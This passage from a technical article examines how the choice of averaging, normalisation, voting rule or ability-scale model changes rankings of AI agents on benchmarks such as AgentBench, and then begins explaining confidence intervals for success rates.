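| Web shopping | 30.7 | 4% | 23.8 | 0.78 |
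| Web browsing | 11.6 | 11% | 7.4 | 0.64 |

Web shopping has the largest spread, so Liu and colleagues are right that it would strongly influence a plain mean of all 27 models. That influence comes from the spread, not from the high average. Among the eight commercial models, the web shopping average is much higher, at 58.8, but the spread is only 4.3, the smallest of any column. Web shopping would therefore have the least influence on a ranking of those eight models by plain mean, even though its scores are the highest.

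Whether one environment's strong influence on the overall score is unfair depends on what the score is for. A company that wants an agent for its online shop has good reason to let web shopping dominate. Liu and colleagues want to measure breadth, which is a reason to stop any one environment from deciding the result, but that goal doesn't determine how much weight each environment should have.

Dividing each column by its average also doesn't solve the problem they describe. It sets every column's average to 1 but leaves the spreads unequal. Web shopping drops from first to sixth in spread, and the card game, the household and the puzzles now have the largest spreads. These three environments have the fewest test tasks, so the rule shifts influence towards the columns with the least evidence.

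If the aim were to give every column equal influence, it would be more direct to subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that every column has a standard deviation of 1. The scores would still depend on the reference pool, and this method would enlarge small differences in columns where the agents are almost equally good.

### A ranking that depends on the puzzles

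The divisors reverse the order of two models from the middle of the table, Anthropic's Claude Instant and Google's chat-bison-001. Claude Instant has the higher overall score (1.60 to 1.39) but the lower plain mean (19.7 to 20.5).

| Column | Claude Instant | chat-bison-001 | Claude Instant's lead in points | Lead after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 16.7 | 9.7 | +7.0 | +0.65 |
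| Database | 18.0 | 19.7 | −1.7 | −0.13 |
| Knowledge graph | 20.8 | 23.0 | −2.2 | −0.16 |
| Card game | 5.9 | 16.6 | −10.7 | −0.89 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 12.6 | 4.4 | +8.2 | +2.34 |
| Household | 30.0 | 18.0 | +12.0 | +0.92 |
| Web shopping | 49.7 | 60.5 | −10.8 | −0.35 |
| Web browsing | 4.0 | 12.0 | −8.0 | −0.69 |
| Mean | 19.7 | 20.5 | −0.8 | +0.21 |

Chat-bison-001 is ahead of Claude Instant in five of the eight columns. Claude Instant leads by 8.2 points in the puzzles and trails by 10.8 points in web shopping, but after division the lead counts almost seven times as much as the deficit. Without the puzzles, chat-bison-001 would be ahead by 1.41 to 1.31 under AgentBench's rule.

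The puzzles carry so much weight because most models did badly on them. Eleven of the 27 scored exactly 0, which pulled the average down to 3.5. If each of the 50 puzzles had five plot points, Claude Instant's lead would amount to about 20 more correct guesses out of 250. Liu and colleagues never argue that the puzzles deserve a third of the total weight, which depends on the models that happened to be in the pool. Someone who cares about lateral thinking might still be happy to let those guesses decide the ranking.

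### A ranking that depends on the reference pool

The ranking of Claude 2 and Claude 1.3 depends on which models we use to calculate the divisors. Claude 2 leads by 2.49 to 2.44 in the published table. If we calculate the divisors from the eight commercial models alone, Claude 1.3 leads by 1.12 to 1.07, although neither model's results have changed.

Removing the 19 open models raises every divisor, but by different amounts. The card game's divisor rises from 12.0 to 30.2, because most open models could barely play. The web-browsing divisor rises only from 11.6 to 15.6, because the open models were not as far behind there. This gives web browsing, Claude 2's worst environment, more weight relative to the other columns. Claude 2's deficit there, measured in pool averages, shrinks from 2.16 to 1.60, but its combined lead in the other seven environments shrinks much more, from 2.51 to 1.21,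 and no longer makes up for the deficit.

Neither pool is clearly the right one. The larger pool is less sensitive to any single model, but three families (Llama 2, CodeLlama and Vicuna, each in three sizes) make up a third of it. If the paper had included fewer of these models, the divisors would have been different.

Liu and colleagues recommend that later studies keep the original divisors, which reduces one part of this problem. Their conference version adds Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4, which score 3.11 and 2.89, and the other models' overall scores stay the same. With fixed divisors, adding a new model cannot reverse the order of two old ones. But the weights still reflect which tasks were difficult for models in 2023, even if every agent in a later comparison is good at the puzzles.

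### AgentTuning's new divisors and its gain of 176%

Zeng and colleagues adopt AgentBench's rule but calculate new divisors. The household divisor is 20 instead of 13.0, for example, and the operating-system divisor is 19 instead of 10.8. GPT-4's overall score on the six held-in environments is 2.75, but the same results would give 3.27 with AgentBench's divisors. Overall scores from the two papers therefore can't be compared, even for the environments they share.

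The paper says it averages over the "evaluated models", but the divisors match the averages of only five of them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the three Llama 2 models. In the household environment, these five score 14, 78, 2, 2 and 6, an average of 20.4. Leaving out the newly trained AgentLM models prevents their scores from changing the scale used to measure them. But five models is a small pool, and GPT-4 alone accounts for over three quarters of the household total.

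On the held-out environments, the overall score rises from 0.51 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 1.40 for AgentLM-70B, which Zeng and colleagues report as a gain of 176%. The plain mean of the same six columns rises from 17.8 to 36.1, a gain of 103%. Both gains are large, but the percentage depends heavily on the weights. The divisor is about 3 for WebArena, a set of realistic websites, and about 61 for ReWOO, a test of reasoning. A rise of 3.2 points in WebArena adds almost as much to the overall score as a rise of 18.5 points in the card game.

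The percentage gain also depends on how low the starting score is. Llama 2 scored below 8 in four of the six held-out columns, and in MiniWoB++, a set of everyday computer tasks, training raised its score from 0.7 to 60.7, a relative gain of more than 8,500% in that column alone. The two smaller models both gained 0.29 on the overall score, but the paper reports +76% for the smallest, which started at 0.38, and +57% for the middle one, which started at 0.49. On the held-in environments, where the largest Llama 2 model started at 0.27, the same calculation gives a gain of more than 800%.

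The comparison with GPT-3.5 depends less on how the scores are averaged. On the held-out environments, GPT-3.5 leads AgentLM-70B by 1.49 to 1.40 on the overall score and by 37.6 to 36.1 on the plain mean. The two averages give about equal support for calling the models "comparable", subject to the uncertainty in each column.

### Rescaling between a minimum and a maximum

Another common method sets the lowest score in each column to 0 and the highest to 1:

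rescaled score = (*s* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Rescaling each column by a minimum and maximum removes differences in unit and starting level. But if the minimum and maximum come from the agents in the table, the highest and lowest scores in a column determine how much each point in that column adds to the overall score.

The choice of models used to rescale the scores can change which model ranks higher overall. In AgentBench's web shopping column, scores run from 0.3 to 64.1 across all 27 models, so chat-bison-001's 10.8-point lead over Claude Instant becomes 0.17 after rescaling. Among the eight commercial models, scores run only from 49.7 to 64.1, and the same lead becomes 0.75. When we average all eight columns, Claude Instant leads by 0.42 to 0.40 if we rescale across all 27 models, but chat-bison-001 leads by 0.24 to 0.19 if we use only the commercial ones.

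*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a related method to compare harnesses. It divides each harness's result on a benchmark by the best result any harness achieved there with the same model, then averages over benchmarks. A score of 80 means that the harness reached, on average, 80% of the best observed result. This is easy to interpret, but a new harness that did very well on one benchmark would lower the others' scores there and reduce that benchmark's influence on their ranking.

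### Improvement over a baseline

Researchers can avoid a pool of competing agents by comparing each agent with a fixed baseline. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, asked seven coding agents to train small machine-learning models for seven tasks, such as classifying images and forecasting temperatures. Each task comes with a simple training script whose result serves as the baseline. The overall score is the average relative improvement:

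improvement = (*s* − baseline) / baseline, if higher scores are better

improvement = (baseline − *s*) / baseline, if lower scores are better

Where higher scores are better, this equals AgentBench's score with a reference pool of one, minus 1, so it also gives more weight to columns with low divisors. In image classification, Claude Opus 4.7 raises accuracy from the baseline's 0.343 to 0.690, a relative improvement of 1.01. In forecasting, it reduces the error from 0.384 to 0.376, a relative improvement of 0.02. Opus 4.7 has the highest overall score, +0.302, and almost half of it comes from image classification. The baseline script trained its image model for only five passes through the data. A longer run would probably have raised the baseline and reduced the task's weight.

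The score also depends on whether we report accuracy or error rate, even though an accuracy of 0.97 and an error rate of 0.03 describe the same result. Kampa and colleagues report accuracy for three of the seven tasks, and under their formula Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT 5.5 by 0.293 to 0.287. If we convert those three accuracies into error rates and apply the formula for metrics where lower is better, GPT 5.5 leads by 0.387 to 0.378. The lead changes because going from 0.806 to 0.972 on a table of forest data is a modest relative gain in accuracy but removes 86% of the errors. A plain mean would not have this problem, because the gap between two agents is the same number of points in accuracy as in error.

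The formula is unusable when the baseline is 0, which is a realistic risk with agents. In *CoEvoBench*, the next example, the starting system completes none of the test tasks in one of the five domains.

### Weights from two reference systems

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoBench*, asked five language models to act as researchers and improve a weaker agent, by training its model or rewriting its harness. They compare the results with two fixed systems. One is the agent before any improvement, with score *B*, and the other is an instruction-tuned version of the same model in a ready-made harness, with score *I*. The weight of each domain is inversely proportional to the gap between the two:

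weight of a domain = [1 / (*I* − *B*)] / [sum of 1 / (*I* − *B*) over all five domains]

With these weights, the share of the overall gap that a researcher closes equals the average share it closes in the five domains. For example, GPT-6 Astra raises the overall score from 1.09 to 31.23, and the reference system scores 37.42, so GPT-6 Astra closes 83% of the gap on average. The method is like min-max scaling, except that the scores of the researchers being compared don't affect either endpoint.

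The weights still depend on the choice of reference systems. Xiao and colleagues ran the study with two weaker agents, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 2 billion, and the formula gives different weights for each:

| Domain | Initial score (9B) | Reference score (9B) | Weight (9B) | Weight (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 0.40 | 29.25 | 25% | 15% |
| Terminal tasks | 2.50 | 46.48 | 17% | 26% |
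| Use of apps | 0.00 | 33.33 | 22% | 36% |
| Telecom customer service | 0.56 | 98.89 | 7% | 6% |
| Tool use and memory | 1.83 | 26.79 | 29% | 16% |

For the 9B agent, a point in tool use and memory counts about four times as much in the overall score as a point in telecom service, because the reference system is poor at tool use and memory but almost perfect at telecom service. The tool use and memory score is itself a weighted average, with 60% for tool use over several turns and 40% for memory.

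A weak reference system increases a domain's weight, and a reference barely better than the initial system would give its domain almost all the weight. A weak reference also makes it easy to close more than the whole gap between the two systems. On app use, GPT-6 Astra scores 37.91 and Claude Opus 5 scores 36.60, both above the reference score of 33.33, and the surplus makes up for shortfalls in other domains. The reference score seems to be low partly because of the ready-made harness. The same instruction-tuned model averaged 48.7 on these tasks with harnesses that the five researchers had written. If Xiao and colleagues had used 48.7 as the reference, the domain's weight would have been 16% instead of 22%.

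In this case the choice of weights doesn't affect the ranking. The plain mean puts the five researchers in the same order for both agents.

### The geometric mean

The geometric mean multiplies the *K* scores and takes the *K*th root:

geometric mean = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*_K)^(1/*K*)

Dividing a column by a constant changes every agent's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The choice of unit, baseline or reference pool therefore can't reverse the order of two agents, as long as it only multiplies or divides whole columns. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for this reason when comparing the speed of computers relative to a reference machine. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), on processor benchmarks, makes the same point and adds that the choice of baseline can change rankings under the arithmetic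 mean. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) applies the idea to language models, recalculating leaderboards with the geometric and harmonic means.

*Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) goes further and calls the arithmetic mean of normalised results "always wrong". That is too strong for AgentBench, because its fixed divisors make the overall score an ordinary weighted mean. The difficulty is justifying the weights. The same work concedes that the geometric mean "has no simple interpretation". For example, the arithmetic mean of success rates per task gives a share of completed tasks, which the geometric mean does not.

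The geometric mean also gives equal ratios equal weight, so a rise from 1 to 2 points counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80. Small differences near zero can therefore change the result a lot, and a single score of 0 makes the overall score 0. Claude 2, which has the second-highest overall score in the original AgentBench table, would fall to 0 because it scored 0 on web browsing. Fifteen of the 27 models have at least one 0 and would share last place.

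A common remedy is to replace zeros with a small number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, sets a floor of 10⁻⁹ on its rescaled scores and reports a negligible effect on the other scores. But the effect on an agent with a 0 can be very large. With a floor of 10⁻⁹ on a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 2's geometric mean would be 2.7 out of 100, slightly below that of Guanaco-65B, an open model that Claude 2 beats in seven of the eight environments. With a floor of 0.01, Claude 2's mean would be 20.5, so the choice of floor would decide its place in the table.

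An ordinary geometric mean also can't be used when an improvement is negative. This happens in the forecasting task of Kampa and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the baseline. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of these problems by taking an arithmetic mean over benchmarks, so that one failed benchmark doesn't reduce the whole score to zero, and then a geometric mean over models, which penalises a harness that works badly with one of them. But because the first mean is arithmetic, the ranking can still depend on the best result in each benchmark.

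The two pairs of AgentBench models show how much these choices matter. All the figures below use the same published scores, and the means per task use the original test counts.

| Method | Claude Instant | chat-bison-001 | Claude 2 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean per environment | 19.7 | 20.5 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| Mean per task | 21.8 | 24.2 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Divided by average, 27 models | 1.60 | 1.39 | 2.49 | 2.44 |
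| Divided by average, 8 commercial models | 0.72 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Minimum to maximum, 27 models | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Minimum to maximum, 8 commercial models | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Geometric mean | 15.1 | 16.0 | 0 | 26.2 |

GPT-4 comes first in the table by every one of these methods, but the order within each of the two pairs depends on how we combine the columns. An overall score printed to two decimal places does not show this.

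## Ranking agents without averaging their scores

All the overall scores above depend on a choice of how many points in one column make up for one point in another, such as web shopping and the puzzles. Researchers can avoid this choice by using only the order of the agents in each environment, as EvoPolicyGym does. The order stays the same if we multiply a column by 100 or add 45 points to every score in it, so differences in unit and floor no longer matter. The choice of metric still matters, because reward and success rate can put the same two agents in a different order.

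Combining the environments' rankings of the agents is like holding an election in which the environments are voters and the agents are candidates. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual rankings into a collective one, includes several voting rules, which can produce different winners.

### Four voting rules and five agents

The table uses the scores that Liu and colleagues published for five of the 2023 models tested on AgentBench. The number in brackets is each model's rank among the five.

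| Environment | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 | Claude 1.3 | Claude Instant | chat-bison-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 32.6 (1) | 18.1 (2) | 9.7 (4.5) | 16.7 (3) | 9.7 (4.5) |
| Database | 36.7 (1) | 27.3 (2) | 22.0 (3) | 18.0 (5) | 19.7 (4) |
| Knowledge graph | 25.9 (3) | 41.3 (1) | 38.9 (2) | 20.8 (5) | 23.0 (4) |
| Card game | 33.7 (3) | 55.5 (1) | 40.9 (2) | 5.9 (5) | 16.6 (4) |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 10.5 (2) | 8.4 (3) | 8.2 (4) | 12.6 (1) | 4.4 (5) |
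| Household | 16.0 (5) | 54.0 (2) | 58.0 (1) | 30.0 (3) | 18.0 (4) |
| Web shopping | 64.1 (1) | 61.4 (2) | 55.7 (4) | 49.7 (5) | 60.5 (3) |
| Web browsing | 20.0 (2) | 0.0 (5) | 25.0 (1) | 4.0 (4) | 12.0 (3) |
| Borda points | 22 | 22 | 18.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Mean win rate | 69% | 69% | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Plain mean | 29.9 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 19.7 | 20.5 |

The Borda count gives an agent one point for each rival it beats in an environment and half a point for each tie, then adds up the points from all environments. The mean win rate is the chance that the agent beats a randomly chosen rival in a randomly chosen environment. With *K* environments and *N* agents,

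mean win rate = Borda points / (*K* × (*N* − 1))

so the two always produce the same ranking.

Pairwise majority compares two agents at a time and ranks higher the one that is ahead in more environments. Chat-bison-001 beats Claude Instant by five environments to three, although its overall score in AgentBench is lower. The Borda count puts Claude Instant ahead, 9 points to 8.5, because most of chat-bison-001's wins are by a single place, whereas in the puzzles Claude Instant is first and chat-bison-001 last.

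The Kemeny ranking is the complete order of the agents that minimizes how often an environment ranks two of them the other way round. Here it is GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Claude 1.3, chat-bison-001, Claude Instant, which conflicts with 21 of the 79 comparisons that are not ties. Five agents have only 120 possible orders, so we can check them all, but AgentBench's 27 models have about 10²⁸, and finding the best order is computationally hard in general.

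GPT-3.5 ties for first under the Borda count and ranks first alone under the Kemeny method, but it is third on both the plain mean and AgentBench's overall score. It beats Claude 2 in five of eight environments, mostly by modest margins, but trails it by 38 points in the household environment.

### What happened when researchers replaced the mean

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, recommend the Kemeny ranking and use the Borda count as a fast approximation to it. They recalculated three leaderboards of language tests, GLUE with 105 systems, SuperGLUE with 24, and XTREME with 15. The best system stayed the same on all three, but on XTREME the third-best system by mean score fell to sixth. Kendall's correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.92, 0.91 and 0.82, so roughly 4%, 5% and 9% of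 pairs of systems switched order.

The changes were larger when they ranked systems on each test item instead of each test. They compared the mean with two versions of this approach on nine datasets, and on eight of them the three methods produced three different winners.

Colombo and colleagues also argue that ranks are more robust. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tests, they reversed the true order in some of the tests. The mean produced a badly wrong ranking after two to five reversals, while their best rank-based method withstood about ten. In the noisier simulations, however, the reversed tests also had a larger spread of scores than the others. The experiment therefore partly measures the effect of one column having a larger scale, which is the weakness of the mean that ranks are designed to remove.

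*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight voting rules and leaves the choice to the user. Plurality counts only first places. The Dowdall rule gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The Copeland rule counts the rivals an agent beats by pairwise majority and subtracts the number it loses to. On GLUE, the human baseline rose from 15th place by mean score to second under plurality and Dowdall, because people came first in several of the tests. On SuperGLUE, plurality, Dowdall and Copeland all put people first, while the mean put a language model first.

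They report much lower correlations with the mean than Colombo and colleagues do. For the Borda count, the figures are 0.41 on GLUE and 0.24 on SuperGLUE. The SuperGLUE figure looks like a mistake, because the two rankings of 22 systems have the same top five and the same bottom seven, and that alone would put the correlation above 0.3. The agreement at the top and bottom is probably more reliable, and it suggests that the Borda count and the mean mostly disagree about systems that rank close together.

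### Arrow's theorem and the third agent

Claude Instant's half-point Borda lead over chat-bison-001 depends on which other agents are in the table, even though adding an agent doesn't change the results of either one. If we add text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model that Liu and colleagues also tested, chat-bison-001 leads by 15.5 points to 13, because it beats text-davinci-002 in seven environments and Claude Instant does so in four. If we instead add the newer text-davinci-003, Claude Instant's lead grows to 2.5 points, 13 to 10.5.

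The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every difficulty of this kind. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings from two or more environments into one overall ranking of three or more agents. No such rule can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings in the environments.
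- If one agent is ahead of another in every environment, it is ahead overall.
- No single environment always determines the overall order.
- The overall order of two agents depends only on their order in each environment, and not on how any third agent does.

The Borda count violates the last condition, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pairwise majority satisfies it but can violate the first by producing a cycle. In the table above, GPT-3.5 beats Claude 2 by five to three, Claude 2 beats Claude 1.3 by six to two, and Claude 1.3 ties with GPT-3.5 at four each. If AgentBench had a ninth environment in which Claude 1.3 did better than GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 would beat GPT-3.5 by five to four. Each of the three would then lose to one of the others, so there would be no best agent under pairwise majority.

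The theorem doesn't apply to a plain mean, because the mean uses the scores themselves. Adding an agent cannot change any other agent's mean. Rofin and colleagues tested this by starting with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard and adding the others one at a time. By the end, the additions had changed the order of the systems already in the ranking about eight times on average under the Borda count, about three times under Copeland and never under the mean.

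### Diverse environments and unstable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that problems are possible but not how severe they are likely to be. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tried to measure this on 18 benchmarks of language and image models. Their diversity measure is 0 if all columns rank the models identically and 1 if the columns agree no more than random rankings would. For AgentBench's eight commercial models, it is about 0.58.

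They measured instability in two ways. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models, then searched for the set of weaker models that would change that order most when added. In more than half of these benchmarks, they could move some model by at least half the length of the list. For seven benchmarks that use mean scores, they considered replacing some of each column's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks all the gaps in a column by the same factor, which has the same effect as giving the column less weight. They again searched for the combination of replacements across columns that would change the ranking most.

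More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for benchmarks based on means and 0.61 for those based on win rates. The Open LLM Leaderboard, with six varied tests and 100 models, had a diversity of 0.82, and reweighting its columns could move one model about 85 places. GLUE, whose tests are more alike, had a diversity of 0.16, and at most 11% of its model pairs changed order.

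These are worst cases, and people don't add models to a leaderboard to disrupt its ranking. Some of the relation is also unavoidable, since reweighting columns that all rank the agents in the same order can't change the overall ranking. But the relation is a problem for tables like AgentBench's, which deliberately cover varied environments, because if agents are good at different things, their overall order must depend on how we weight those things.

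Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so Arrow's first condition asks for too much. They describe three patterns under which pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking and meets the other conditions. The first two also require an odd number of voters:

- The rankings are single-peaked if we can place the agents along a line, for example from small to large, so that each voter has one favourite spot and likes agents less the further they are from it in either direction.
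- They are group-separable if we can divide any set of three or more agents into two groups so that every voter places one group entirely above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better.
- They are nearly unanimous if any two voters disagree about at most one pair of agents.

Gordienko and colleagues tested these patterns on results from HELM, a collection of language-model tests, for the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. Their voters were metrics, such as accuracy and response time, rather than environments. They combined 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics with the 57 subjects, which gave 198,702 cases. Pairwise majority was consistent in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

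Most of this consistency came from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. Pairwise majority was consistent in every case when the voters were three versions of accuracy, but in 80.84% of cases when they were one version of accuracy, response time and answer length. The mixed set of metrics is closer to a table of varied environments. In another test, on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning problems, only four matched any of the three patterns, although 40 had a consistent majority ranking anyway.

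AgentBench doesn't match the single-peaked pattern. In that pattern, the agents lie along a line, and only the two at its ends can come last. But in AgentBench, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Claude Instant and chat-bison-001 each come last in at least one environment. AgentBench also has an even number of environments, which allows ties.

For such cases, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for one agent that beats all the others and, if there is none, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every agent outside it. Among the five agents above, that group is GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 1.3. If we include GPT-4, it beats each of the five by at least six environments to two and is the clear winner. Such a short list is less satisfying than a full ranking, but it more accurately reflects what we can conclude from these votes.

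### Environments that are nearly the same

Designers can also influence a vote by environment, because they decide what counts as a separate environment. If AgentBench had divided its puzzles into four environments with similar results, Claude Instant would beat chat-bison-001 six to five. Five of AgentGym's 14 environments are small tests of tool use, so an agent good at calling tools could collect five votes for what may be largely one skill.

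Rofin and colleagues let users group environments and give each group the same total weight. With equal weight for AgentBench's code, game and web groups, chat-bison-001 beats Claude Instant 2 to 1. But each environment has to be either in a group or out of it, so users must decide, for example, whether a text-based household environment counts as a game.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) replaces the groups with distances. The designer specifies the distance between any two environments, and a formula gives less weight to environments with close neighbours. Berriaud and Wattenhofer require that every environment keeps some weight, that near-copies receive nearly equal weights, and that small changes in distance cause only small changes in weight. Adding a near-copy may take weight from its neighbours but should barely affect the weights of distant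 environments. They prove that such formulas exist when we can represent the environments as points in ordinary geometric space.

The obvious rule, giving a cluster of near-copies exactly the weight of one environment, conflicts with these requirements. Suppose a table has one coding environment and three very similar web shops. If the shops are equally alike, symmetry gives coding 1/2 and each shop 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the rule first splits the shops' half equally between the pair and the third shop. The third shop then gets 1/4 and each shop in the pair gets 1/8. These weights apply however similar all three shops are, so a tiny change in the distances between them can shift a lot of weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore allow the cluster's total weight to vary somewhat.

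Their method requires the designer to choose the distances between environments, and the result is only as good as those distances. We could estimate them from how similarly agents perform in two environments, but the weights would again depend on which agents are in the pool. Basing the distances on the environments' content avoids this but requires more judgment.

Designers can also remove redundant columns. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose a smaller set of columns that preserves, within a margin *ε*, how often each agent reaches each rank. Borda scores also change little. In the worst case, the number of columns needed grows with 1/*ε*², so the guarantee is more useful for suites with hundreds of tests than for a table with eight.

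### Ranks ignore the size of a lead

The main objection to all these voting rules is that they ignore how far apart agents are. Claude 2 leads Claude Instant by 49.6 points in the card game and by 1.4 points, or two tasks out of 144, on the operating system tasks. Pairwise majority counts each lead as one win, and it would count a single extra success in an AgentGym column with 20 tasks the same way.

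The Borda count doesn't solve this, because it counts the places between two agents and ignores the gap between their scores. Among AgentBench's eight commercial models, text-davinci-003 and chat-bison-001 are three places apart in web shopping, but their scores differ by only 1.2 points. In household tasks, Claude 2 scores 24 points higher than Claude Instant but ranks only one place above it. When several agents have similar scores, chance differences can therefore produce large differences in Borda points.

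Chat-bison-001's victory over Claude Instant depends on such small leads. Of its five wins, one is by 1.7 points (database) and another by 2.2 points (knowledge graph). The database lead amounts to five tasks out of 300. If Claude Instant had solved six more database tasks, the vote would be four to four, and if it had also led in the knowledge graph, it would have won five to three. It would help to count a column as a tie when the lead could easily be due to chance, but we first need to work out which leads those are.

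Ignoring the size of a lead can still be reasonable. If we don't know whether ten points in web shopping matter more than two in the puzzles, a method that depends on the answer gives false precision. Ranks make sense when the units are hard to interpret and the gaps are clear, but much less sense for a table of success rates, where a point means basically the same thing in every column and many gaps are small.

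### Fitting one ability scale to many benchmarks

A statistical model can keep some information about the size of each lead without treating points as equal across columns. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every AI model an ability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. They assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

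A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. With a slope of 3, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score 82%, and one a full unit above it should score 95%. The first half unit of ability adds 32 points and the second adds only 13, so a one-point gain near 100% represents a larger increase in ability than a one-point gain near 50%.

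A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores, so models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible combinations. A plain mean or a Borda count would need some rule for filling in the missing scores.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch AI updates the index as new results arrive. The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to them.

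The method's strongest assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but find it a useful approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted scale explained 81% of the variation on average. When a model is better at some kinds of task than others, its single ability score is a compromise between them and can misjudge its performance on a particular benchmark. The scale underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the software bugs of SWE-Bench Verified. On GeoBench, which uses images, it underestimated Google's Gemini models and overestimated several Claude models.

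*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) provides some support for a general scale. It compares Epoch's index with an ability measure built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. A correlation this high is easier to get when the models range from weak to very strong, and it doesn't show whether the index can separate two models of similar ability.

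The formula also assumes that scores run from 0 to 100%. A graded reward with a high floor, such as WebShop's, would need an adjusted lower limit. Every benchmark score counts equally in the basic fit, whether it comes from 20 questions or from MMLU's roughly 16,000. As Ho and colleagues point out, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, so near-duplicates are a problem here too. Because the fit estimates everything together, adding new models can change the fitted slopes and possibly the order of two existing models.

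Some of these problems disappear if researchers fit the scale to individual runs. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts Epoch's method to do this. For each run, it records the metrics on which the agent beat a human reference solution and how far the agent's final score was above or below the reference. The results on each metric show which parts of a task are hard, and the score difference distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. A task's difficulty is the ability at which an agent passes it half the time. The resulting index puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and ranks the agents almost exactly as their pass rates do. When every agent attempts the same tasks, the main benefit of the fitted scale may therefore be its difficulty estimates rather than a better ranking.

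## How much a result from 20, 50 or 200 tasks can tell

All the methods above start from the scores in the table. But an agent that scores 50% on 20 tasks could easily have scored 40% or 60% on 20 others of the same kind. For a success rate, we can estimate the size of these chance differences from two published numbers, the rate and the number of tasks.

### Standard error and confidence interval

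Suppose researchers draw *n* tasks at random from a much larger collection, and the agent completes a share *p* of them. The standard error is the typical distance between *p* and the agent's true success rate, meaning the rate that unlimited testing on such tasks would give:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

GPT-4 completed 39 of AgentBench's 50 household tasks, a success rate of 78% with a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 50), or about 5.9 points. For a given number of tasks, the standard error is largest when the success rate is 50%. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

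A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, it contains the true value 95% of the time. The best-known version relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve. About 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, which gives the normal interval:

normal interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

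For GPT-4's household score, it runs from 67% to 89%.

The formula is less reliable for small tests. The standard error depends on the agent's true success rate, which is unknown, so the formula uses the observed rate instead. If an agent completes all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of 0, even though an agent that sometimes fails can also complete 20 tasks in a row.

### Three better intervals

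The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result. For each candidate rate, it calculates the standard error from that rate, then keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two limits gives

Wilson interval = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

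The centre of the interval lies between *p* and 50%. Both limits stay between 0 and 100%, and the interval never shrinks to a point.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. If the agent completed *x* tasks, the lower limit is the true success rate that would produce *x* or more completed tasks in only 2.5% of tests. The upper limit is the rate that would produce *x* or fewer in only 2.5% of tests. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary.

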